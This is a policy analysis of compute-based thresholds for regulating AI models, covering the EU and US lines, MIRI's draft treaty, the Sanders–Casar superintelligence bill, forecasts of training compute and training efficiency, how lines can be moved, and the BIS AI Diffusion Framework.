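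The best-known case for cyberattacks is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Guesses about its training compute range from 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. If the trend continued, other models would have caught up by around November 2026. Some of those models may have used much less compute, but Anthropic hasn't said which of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those can hack as well as Mythos Preview.

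This kind of evidence can lower an estimate of the danger point much more easily than it can raise it. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a dangerous capability, then that much compute is enough to produce it. If the model fails a test for the capability, a more skilled developer might still succeed with the same compute, or the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do. MIRI lists such failures by testers among its reasons for distrusting evaluations, along with tests that don't match real conditions and a failure to study how models work together.

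The results undermine rules that assume existing models can't cause critical harm, an assumption Wiener made when defending SB 1047. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI would not rule out such harm from some of their own models. A new line just above the frontier would exempt Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, so its supporters would have to argue that the companies' safeguards are good enough or that other laws cover those models.

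Supporters of a ban also need to say which danger they mean. MIRI describes the models of 2025 as not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", while citing the companies' warnings about biological and chemical weapons. These positions are consistent because MIRI's treaty is about superintelligence. But a government that mainly fears a man-made pandemic couldn't use MIRI's judgement as a reason to leave those models unrestricted.

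### How large a safety buffer?

A line set at the danger point would be too high even if the estimate of that point were correct, because post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP to become dangerous without such improvements, one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP could become equally dangerous with them. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about one order of magnitude, which would put the line at 10^25 FLOP, in the middle of that range.

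How much of this factor a drafter should apply depends on which improvements the estimate already includes. Anthropic tested Opus 4 after post-training, so an estimate based on its compute already reflects the improvements available in 2025. A drafter who divides that estimate by the full factor assumes that future improvements will be as large as past ones. Heim and Koessler intend the buffer only for improvements that developers haven't found yet.

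Here is what a cautious drafter would get by treating Opus 4 as the danger point and applying the full range:

(7.5 × 10^25) ÷ 20 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

(1.5 × 10^26) ÷ 5 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's line is inside this range. The US line is more than three times the range's upper end, and MIRI's ban is about a quarter of its lower end. This range is probably as close to a danger-based line as the public evidence allows, but it depends on outsiders' guesses about one model's compute and on a company being unable to rule out one kind of harm.

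A buffer is still needed even if post-training compute counts towards the line, as it does in California. In the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from a small robotics model, fine-tuning added about 14 percent to the pre-training compute. At that rate, a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would reach 5.7 × 10^25, well below 10^26, even if fine-tuning made it as capable as a model several times larger. Reasoning models use more compute for post-training, but the gain in capability can still be far out of proportion to post-training's share of compute.

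A buffer can be too large. Heim and Koessler note that some improvements work better on larger models, so a small model may gain less from them. A buffer also covers many harmless models, which matters much more if crossing the line triggers a ban than if it triggers a test.

### The separate line for biology

The 2023 US order set a second line, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. This was a thousandth of the general line.

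Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that one model had passed the biological line by July 2024. It was probably xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, for which the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A paper on xTrimoPGLM had appeared in July 2023, three months before the order, so the biological line was already below the largest biological model when it was set, while the general line was above every known model. By July 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale had also just announced a protein model, ESM3, and reported about 10^24 FLOP for it.

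A special line makes sense in principle, since a narrow model can be dangerous in its own field with far less compute. But Heim and Koessler are unsure about this one. Researchers have not established good scaling laws for specialised tools such as those that predict protein structures, and data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models. The tools also need about 100 times less compute than general models, so a line low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories. Heim and Koessler think compute lines could suit language models focused on biology, such as ESM3, although the evidence there is thin too.

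The word "mainly" leaves another gap. Developers would have to report a model trained on 60 percent biological sequences above 10^23 FLOP, but they could use a thousand times as much compute on one trained on 40 percent before having to report it. General-purpose models like Opus 4 would be subject only to the higher threshold, even though their developers have issued some of the most prominent warnings about biological weapons.

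### Lines drawn by capability

A law could instead name the dangerous capabilities and ban any model that has them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes this approach but has not become law. It defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

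The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of them, which are the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

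Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. A trait also qualifies if it "could lead to" superintelligence, so the bill would punish people for what a later system might do.

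The criticism seems right about what the text covers. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous existing models are, and the evidence from Opus 4 and Mythos Preview partly supports the sponsors. But the ban on possession could criminalize people who have downloaded an open-weight model, a problem MIRI's draft avoids.

A deeper problem is that most of these traits come in degrees. Almost any chatbot can deceive somebody, and a good chemistry textbook gives some help with designing a weapon. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether the doubling METR measured counts as "greatly" accelerating research. To settle such disputes, a regulator would need a test and a pass mark. The obvious way to choose the pass mark is to look at existing models' scores, which brings back the difficulty a capability line was supposed to avoid.

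A developer also can't test a model for a trait until after training, when the developer may already have broken the law. The bill addresses this with a compute line. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The EU requires tests and safeguards at 10^25 FLOP rather than a pause. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, which is true for models below that level that have none of the six traits.

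In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that it might win Republican votes. The original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would have to specify how much AI may contribute to AI research before the work becomes illegal. If Congress set the limit at a doubling in the pace of progress, METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may already have reached it.

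## What happens to a fixed line as computing power and training methods improve?

Developers train models with more compute each year, so more models exceed a fixed line. They also find better training methods, so models below the line become more capable. An agency enforcing a line at 10^25 FLOP therefore has to supervise a growing number of models, while some models that warrant supervision remain below the line.

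Suppose the training compute of the largest model grows by a factor of g each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r. After t years:

distance from the frontier = distance at the start ÷ g^t

capability possible at the line = what (line × r^t) FLOP would have produced at the start

Since 2020, g has averaged about 5. Central estimates of r mostly range from 3 to 20, with very wide margins of error.

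### Larger training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Its 2024 report, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, had recommended a figure of 4 to 5. At fivefold a year, training compute doubles about every five months and grows tenfold every 17 months. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing performance a dollar buys rises about 1.5-fold.

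The table shows when the first known model passed each line, according to Epoch's data.

| Line | First known model above it | Date | Time since the previous line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | FLAN 137B (Google), 2.0 × 10^24 | September 2021 | |
| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | March 2023 | 18 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26 | February 2025 | 23 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | none publicly reported by early December 2026 | | 22 months so far |

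From FLAN to Grok 3, the largest known run grew about 230-fold in 41 months, or 4.9-fold a year, which fits Epoch's trend. Growth in the public record has been much slower since. GPT-6 Astra, which was out by September 2026, 19 months after Grok 3, reportedly used only about twice as much compute. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Companies may have kept larger runs secret, or growth may have slowed recently, which an average that starts in 2020 can hide.

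Transformer offered two explanations for a slowdown in 2025. First, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 chips for months, when OpenAI had perhaps 500,000 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Second, companies had found that training models to reason gave comparable improvements with much less compute.

The chip shortage, at least, is easing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Under the assumptions in the first section's table, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in under three weeks and 10^28 in about six and a half months. Its owner has other uses for it, but frontier training compute could still grow tenfold fairly quickly.

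Growth of 5 times a year looks hard to sustain over a longer period. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, and a single training run can't take a rising share of the world's chips forever. Longer runs have also contributed about a third of past growth. Epoch AI found that training times had grown 1.4 times a year, and expects them to reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and methods. If training times stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months.

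Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts, largely from hardware, that the largest training run will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. The forecast started from a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Nesov has since used a much lower figure for the related Fable 5. But even if the 2028 forecast is five times too high, a line at 10^27 FLOP will be well below the frontier by then.

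The next table shows each line's distance from the frontier at three dates.

| Line | October 2023 (GPT-4) | July 2025 (Grok 4) | December 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, if close to 10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 48 | 2 | 1 |

The US executive order set its line at almost five times the compute of the largest known model. Twenty-one months later, the same line was a fifth of the largest known model's compute. The order was in force for only the first 15 of those months. Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, so by its figures the ratio had not changed.

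### How many models a fixed line covers

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each line by first projecting the world's supply of AI computing power. They assume this supply grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They also assume developers use 40 percent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent for models released in the following two years. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They run the simulation 1,000 times, varying inputs such as the largest model's share of total training compute.

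The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released up to the given date, and the last row counts only models released that year.

| Models covered | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
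| above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models above a fixed line rises every year. In the median forecast, 22 models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. If the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 people at the end of 2028, each person would be responsible for four or five models.

The forecast in the last row is steady partly because the method allocates roughly the same share of compute each year to models near the largest. The actual count varied more, between 7 and 19 from 2020 to 2023. Kumar and Manning's intervals contain all the counts for those years, but this is a weak test because they fitted their model to the same data.

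Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting from spending on the largest run and the number of notable models that developers publish each year. In its median scenario, about 10 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and only one or two companies keep up, and rises to 528 if investors put a trillion dollars into the largest cluster. When Epoch applied its method to data up to 2022, the forecasts for 2024 were off by five models on average.

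The two forecasts are close for the end of 2026, with medians of 24 and 30 models above 10^26 FLOP. They aren't independent, because both extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models. That database omits many models far below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. So forecasts for the 10^25 line will probably become too low as the frontier moves further above it.

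Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks about right so far. Epoch AI counted 33 models above that line in mid-2025, halfway between their figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, though their forecast was only a few months old. In 2024, Epoch AI counted about two new models a month above the line. At that pace, the total would be near 70 by December 2026, compared with a median forecast of 77.

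The forecasts for 10^26 look too high. Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra have published compute figures above that level. Claude Opus 4 and a few of Anthropic's newer models might also exceed it, which would bring the total to about seven or eight, still below the low end of Kumar and Manning's interval, which is 12. Other recent models from Google and OpenAI could make up the difference, since their compute isn't publicly known. But Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26, which suggests that leading companies are releasing fewer models of that size than the forecasts assumed. At 10^27, the median forecast was two models and the public record has none, which is within the interval.

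### Better training methods

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho uses comparisons like this one to calculate that training methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 32 to about 3,000. A fixed line just above GPT-3's training compute would have exempted both GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

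The most quoted estimate is that training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI cited when it explained its lines. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that other sources give similar numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a factor of about 3, based on how fast the price of running open models fell after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That is indirect evidence for a training line, because the cost of running a model may fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

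Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale to compare old and new models. According to Ho's summary, its main method gives 6 times a year and two alternatives give 10 and 20. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher measured how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach each capability level fell. One way of averaging the results gives nearly 60 times a year, though Ho reports that Scher's overall guess is 20. A 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker still found 3.

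| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 | mostly pre-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2–50 | mostly pre-training |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 | mostly pre-training, for catching up with existing models |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 | all training, including post-training |

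In May 2025, Epoch AI described existing estimates as ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Nine months later, Ho's 80 percent interval was 2 to 50 times a year, so the extra research has made the uncertainty look larger.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. To measure progress, researchers need models of similar capability from different dates with known training compute, and there are few of them. Comparing a single pair can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and by Epoch's estimates used a fifth of the training compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve by a factor of 244 million in a year. More likely, OpenAI was already better at training than xAI. Statistical models that ignore such differences between companies can be very inaccurate, and Whitfill has argued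 that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates.

The studies also measure different things. Scher's figure measures how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. That is close to what a treaty drafter needs to know, but developers often catch up with help from a larger model, through distillation or synthetic data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger language model's abilities with about 3 percent of the larger model's training compute. The larger model has to exist first, so this kind of progress can't by itself take a small model beyond the frontier.

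Some of the measured progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, modern methods would be more than 20,000 times more efficient than older ones. Most of the gain would come from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as models get larger. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

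If companies get part of their measured gains by moving to larger runs, a developer held to a fixed line of 10^24 FLOP will miss that part and improve more slowly than developers at the frontier. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest. Better data probably helps small runs too, so those gains would continue at the line.

### What a developer could train within a 10^24 FLOP limit

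At 3 times a year, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP could match after two years what takes

10^24 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

with the methods of today. That is a little over twice the compute of DeepSeek-R1 and just short of the EU's line. With Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, the equivalent is 10^26 FLOP, which is the US line. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column shows how long it would take before a run of 10^24 could match today's largest reported run, at about 10^27.

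| Improvement per year | Equivalent after 1 year | Equivalent after 2 years | Time to match 10^27 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^26 | 3 years |
| 20 times | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.7 years |

The evidence doesn't rule out either the lowest or the highest estimated rate of improvement. At the lowest rate, the limit should keep models below today's frontier for about six years, but at the highest it would fail before a slow negotiation had finished.

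The same arithmetic applies to the lines already in law. If training efficiency improves only 3 times a year, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2026 is equivalent to one trained with 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023, more than a hundred times GPT-4's compute. The drafters of the executive order would have wanted to hear about such a model in 2023, but a line at 10^26 FLOP exempts its 2026 equivalent.

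At these rates, the Commission would have to raise the EU's line about fivefold a year to follow the frontier, or lower it at least threefold a year to keep covering a given level of capability. After two years, a line that started at 10^25 FLOP would be at 2.5 × 10^26 under the first policy and at most 1.1 × 10^24 under the second, more than two orders of magnitude apart. If methods improved tenfold a year, the lower line would be at 10^23, and thousands of ordinary developers might have to report.

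### Reasoning models and old anchors

Reasoning models have made older models' training compute a worse guide to what the same amount of compute can produce now. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On some tests, the move to reasoning improved results as much as the Transformer had. Ho cites an estimate that reasoning improved early reasoning models' performance on difficult science and mathematics questions as much as about ten times more training compute would have.

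A drafter in 2023 might have set the line by reference to GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and answered without first reasoning at length. If training a model to reason gives a tenfold gain, a model with the same pre-training as GPT-4 could do as well on the tests used to measure that gain as a non-reasoning model trained with 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting post-training towards the line, as California does, corrects for only a little of this. Even if the developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the total would be 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of what the non-reasoning model would need.

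The compute a model uses while answering doesn't count towards any of the training lines, although reasoning models get much of their advantage from using more of it. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44 percent of its compute in 2025 to run models. If companies use more of their chips this way, fewer models will be above each line than forecast, and some of those below it will be more capable than their training compute suggests.

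### Under a treaty that stops large runs

If every country obeyed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the number of models above the limit would stop growing, and the largest model's training compute would stay at about 10^27 FLOP, or about 1,000 times the limit. Training methods could still improve, so the treaty's success would depend almost entirely on how fast they did.

A ban might speed up work on training efficiency. A company that can't train a larger model could legally train a better one only by getting more out of the compute it is allowed. It would still have its researchers and, in monitored facilities, a huge number of chips for experiments.

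There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. Researchers couldn't use the gains that depend on scale or test new methods in large runs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Under a ban, though, a method would only have to work at 10^24 FLOP. Distillation would also continue for as long as people could run the old large models, so small models could get closer to the frontier as it stood when the treaty began.

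Because the ban could last for decades, even slow progress would matter. If methods improved by only 1.5 times a year, half the usual estimate, 20 years would multiply what 10^24 FLOP can do by

1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

and a legal run would be equivalent to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP today, more than any reported run. To keep legal runs below the equivalent of 10^27 for 20 years, governments would have to hold progress to about 1.4 times a year. Methods may have natural limits that they reach well before then, but nobody knows where those are.

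The compute limits in MIRI's draft depend on its research ban and its list of approved methods, because better training methods would let developers train more capable models within the same limits. If the ban and the list worked perfectly, a run of 10^24 FLOP could not produce a more capable model in 2046 than on the treaty's first day, so the limits would never need to change to account for better methods.

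The weak point is runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would inspect. If secret research kept making training 3 times more efficient each year, a run of about that size could match today's 10^24 FLOP run after a little over four years.

Cheaper chips would let more people attempt a training run of a given size. At the current rate of improvement, a run of 10^24 FLOP that costs $1.4 million to $4.9 million in 2026 would cost $26,000 to $91,000 in ten years. A treaty that also restricted chip production could slow this fall in cost.

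A cap above the frontier, like the one at 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human*, would at first let training compute keep growing while methods improved. Companies would scale up until they reached the cap, and more models would collect just below it as other companies caught up. Companies at the cap would then improve their models mainly through better methods, as under a lower ban, but from a higher starting point. If better methods made training 3 times more efficient each year, a developer at the cap could after two years match a model trained today with 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

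## Who can move a line, and by what rule?

A fixed line covers more models each year, and the models below it become more capable, so a law or treaty has to specify who may raise or lower the line and what happens if they can't agree.

### Reasons to raise a line and reasons to lower it

Better training methods are the main reason to lower a line. Heim and Koessler treat the rate at which methods improve as the fastest a regulator might need to lower it, because harm also depends on attackers and defences. Suppose that in a year when methods improve threefold, hospitals and power companies fix most of the software flaws that a model at the line could exploit. The regulator could then lower the line more slowly, leave it alone or even raise it. But Heim and Koessler also mention that attackers may become more numerous. The line might then have to fall faster than methods improve, so their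 upper limit holds only if nothing else gets worse.

Cheaper computing, by contrast, does not make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more dangerous, but it lets more people afford to train one. Heim and Koessler accept that this may be a reason to raise a line, since start-ups and academics would otherwise face duties written for large companies, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. They add that raising it for this reason means accepting more risk. That risk could be considerable if the newcomers are less careful than the companies the line originally covered.

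Better methods also make a given level of capability cheaper to reach, so new developers can reach it. To keep covering that capability, a regulator has to lower the compute limit and supervise more and more small developers, and exempting them means giving up on covering it.

Finally, regulators learn more about which models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler expect this to raise the lines over time, because regulators set the current lines as a precaution and may find that many of the models above them are harmless. Since 2025 the evidence has been less reassuring. If a regulator received a warning about a model just below a line, similar to the one Anthropic gave about Claude Opus 4, it would have reason to lower that line.

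One way to avoid repeated decisions is to state the line in effective compute, which adjusts for better methods:

effective compute = training compute × improvement in methods since a reference date

Suppose a law had set a line at 10^26 effective FLOP with October 2023 as its reference date. If methods improved threefold a year, the line in actual FLOP would have fallen by October 2026 to

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

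At tenfold a year, the limit would have fallen to 10^23 FLOP. Both rates are within the range of current estimates, so a developer planning a run of 10^24 FLOP couldn't tell whether the law applied. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet. Researchers disagree about which performance test to base it on and when in a model's life to run that test, and outsiders would need company secrets to check the result. Some companies, which have this information for their own models, use effective compute internally to decide when a model needs new safety tests.

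### Three procedures for changing the number

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP line when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal change it can make without passing a new law. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six, so this step is fast enough. The slower step is the Commission's proposal of a new number, which it had not publicly made by early December 2026.

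Kumar and Manning point out that the EU can move its line in either direction, but the article's wording supports some reasons for doing so more explicitly than others. It lists better algorithms and "increased hardware efficiency" as developments to consider, but not better knowledge of risks or changes in society's defences, which Heim and Koessler consider crucial. They also suspect that the reference to hardware efficiency reflects a misunderstanding, since better hardware doesn't change what a given amount of compute can produce.

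The 2023 US executive order had a simpler procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could change the line after consulting other departments and the intelligence services, none of which had a formal veto. The order gave no criteria for choosing a new number. Heim and Koessler thought the Secretary should consider whether to change the line at least every couple of months. The Secretary could have acted quickly, but the interim line was still in place when President Trump revoked the order, which he could do alone in a day.

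MIRI's draft treaty has two procedures for changing a compute limit. Ordinarily, a technical body proposes a new limit, and either of the two initial members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not make clear whether a Council member could veto the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could impose it again after it lapsed.

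Thirty days is a short time even in AI. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by about 9 percent in that time, and at MIRI's highest estimate of 60-fold a year, by about 40 percent. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, which is much too slow for compute limits, because methods could improve 27-fold between conferences even at the lower rate.

Scher and colleagues note that countries have never formally amended the Outer Space Treaty or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their draft avoids that problem by letting the Council adopt amendments alone, so two governments could change the treaty quickly if they agree. Other countries may suggest amendments but cannot vote on them. A country that dislikes a new limit can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

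The main obstacle under this draft is therefore getting the two governments to agree, not speed. If they don't agree, the old limit stays. Scher and colleagues present this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also blocks tightening. Suppose researchers in one country find a way to train much better models within 10^24 FLOP. The Director-General cuts the limit to 10^23, but that country's government, which benefits from the discovery, refuses to approve the cut. After 30 days the limit returns to 10^24. MIRI could fix this by keeping emergency cuts in place until both governments agree to lift them, but the Director-General would then have far more power, and governments might be less willing to sign.

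Who gains from delay depends on which change is pending. In the EU, delay mostly benefits companies with efficient models below the line. Under a ban, a government that expects to make the most progress within the limit gains while the others argue about lowering it. A government that fears AI more than it wants new models gains from delay in raising the limit, provided that the ban on research is working. If research continues, developers can train more capable models within the same limit.

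### Lines that follow the largest model

Drafters can also write a rule that moves the line automatically. Heim and Koessler describe setting it either at the compute of the largest model or an order of magnitude below that. They would still let regulators adjust the line by hand under either version, since the size of the largest model is a poor indicator of risk.

In a hypothetical market, the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the line is set at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If another company then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the line rises to 2 × 10^26.

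| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Before the new run | After the new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | covered | covered |
| B | 1.5 × 10^26 | covered | exempt |
| C | 8 × 10^25 | covered | exempt |
| D | 3 × 10^25 | exempt | exempt |
| E (new) | 2 × 10^27 | | covered |

The new run raised everyone's line fourfold. This exempted B and C, although nobody had changed them and they can do exactly as much harm as before.

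Under a reporting rule this may be acceptable. The regulator has already seen B and C, and its staff can concentrate on E, which nobody understands yet. The number of new models to examine each year should stay fairly steady, as Kumar and Manning forecast. If B and C still worry the regulator, the law could keep some duties, such as reporting incidents, for any model the line has ever covered.

A moving line works much worse as a cap on training, though the reason depends on where the cap is set. Suppose nobody may train a model with more than twice the compute of the largest existing one. If the largest took 10^27 FLOP, a company can legally train with 2 × 10^27, which raises the cap to 4 × 10^27. After ten such runs, the cap is about a thousand times higher, because the rule limits the size of each increase but not the total.

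If the cap is set at or below the largest existing model, no run that complies with it can exceed that model. The cap therefore works like a fixed number unless a developer breaks the rule or an international project with an exemption trains a larger model. If a government secretly trained a model with 10^28 FLOP when the previous largest took 10^27, the limit for everyone else would rise tenfold once the run became known. Negotiators could prevent this by tying the cap to the largest model on the day the treaty was signed, but the cap would then be a fixed number.

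The claim that moving lines suit reporting rules but defeat the purpose of caps is mostly right. A cap that stays above the frontier as it moves permits unlimited growth. If the cap is set at or below the frontier, it moves only when someone cheats, and then the limit loosens for everyone else.

Either kind of rule also depends on a figure that outsiders may not know. GPT-6 Astra reportedly took close to 10^27 FLOP to train, so a line set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would be near 10^26. If the true figure were 5 × 10^26, the line would have been at 5 × 10^25, and companies with models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 would discover that they had missed their duties. They could file late under a reporting rule, but under a ban they would have committed an offence without any way of knowing it.

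### The AI Diffusion Framework and the best open-weight model

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule with a partly moving compute threshold. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting operations after the main training run. The government would usually approve exports to companies from listed allied countries and refuse others, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Open-weight models needed no licence, because US export rules don't cover published technology.

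The framework also exempted closed models that were behind the best open-weight model. ArentFox Schiff describes this in terms of compute, which makes the line

the higher of 10^26 and the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model

In January 2025 the largest well-documented open-weight model was Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line stayed at 10^26 FLOP. If the most advanced open-weight model had instead been trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, American companies could have exported closed models trained with up to that much compute without a licence.

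Another law firm's summary, Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs and Certain Closed AI Model* (2025), instead describes the exempt models as "less powerful" than the most advanced open-weight ones. The difference could matter because DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to have raised a line based on compute. Under a test based on capability, R1 could still have exempted a closed model that it outperformed, even one trained with far more compute. Companies could classify their own models using government guidance, or ask the Bureau for a ruling.

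Under a further rule, a model that a company built on an open-weight model lost the exemption if its additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the compute of the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The first figure is a quarter of 10^26, so the percentage would have set the limit once an open-weight model passed the general line of 10^26. A version of Llama 3.1 405B with 2.5 × 10^25 operations of extra training would still have totaled only 6.3 × 10^25, too little for the control to apply.

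AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) contains a similar percentage. Some approved data-centre operators could not train controlled models outside the allied countries without permission, but they could fine-tune one there with up to 25 percent of its original training operations. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, that allows 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, as much as the general line. A limit set as a percentage rises as models are trained with more compute, even if nobody amends it.

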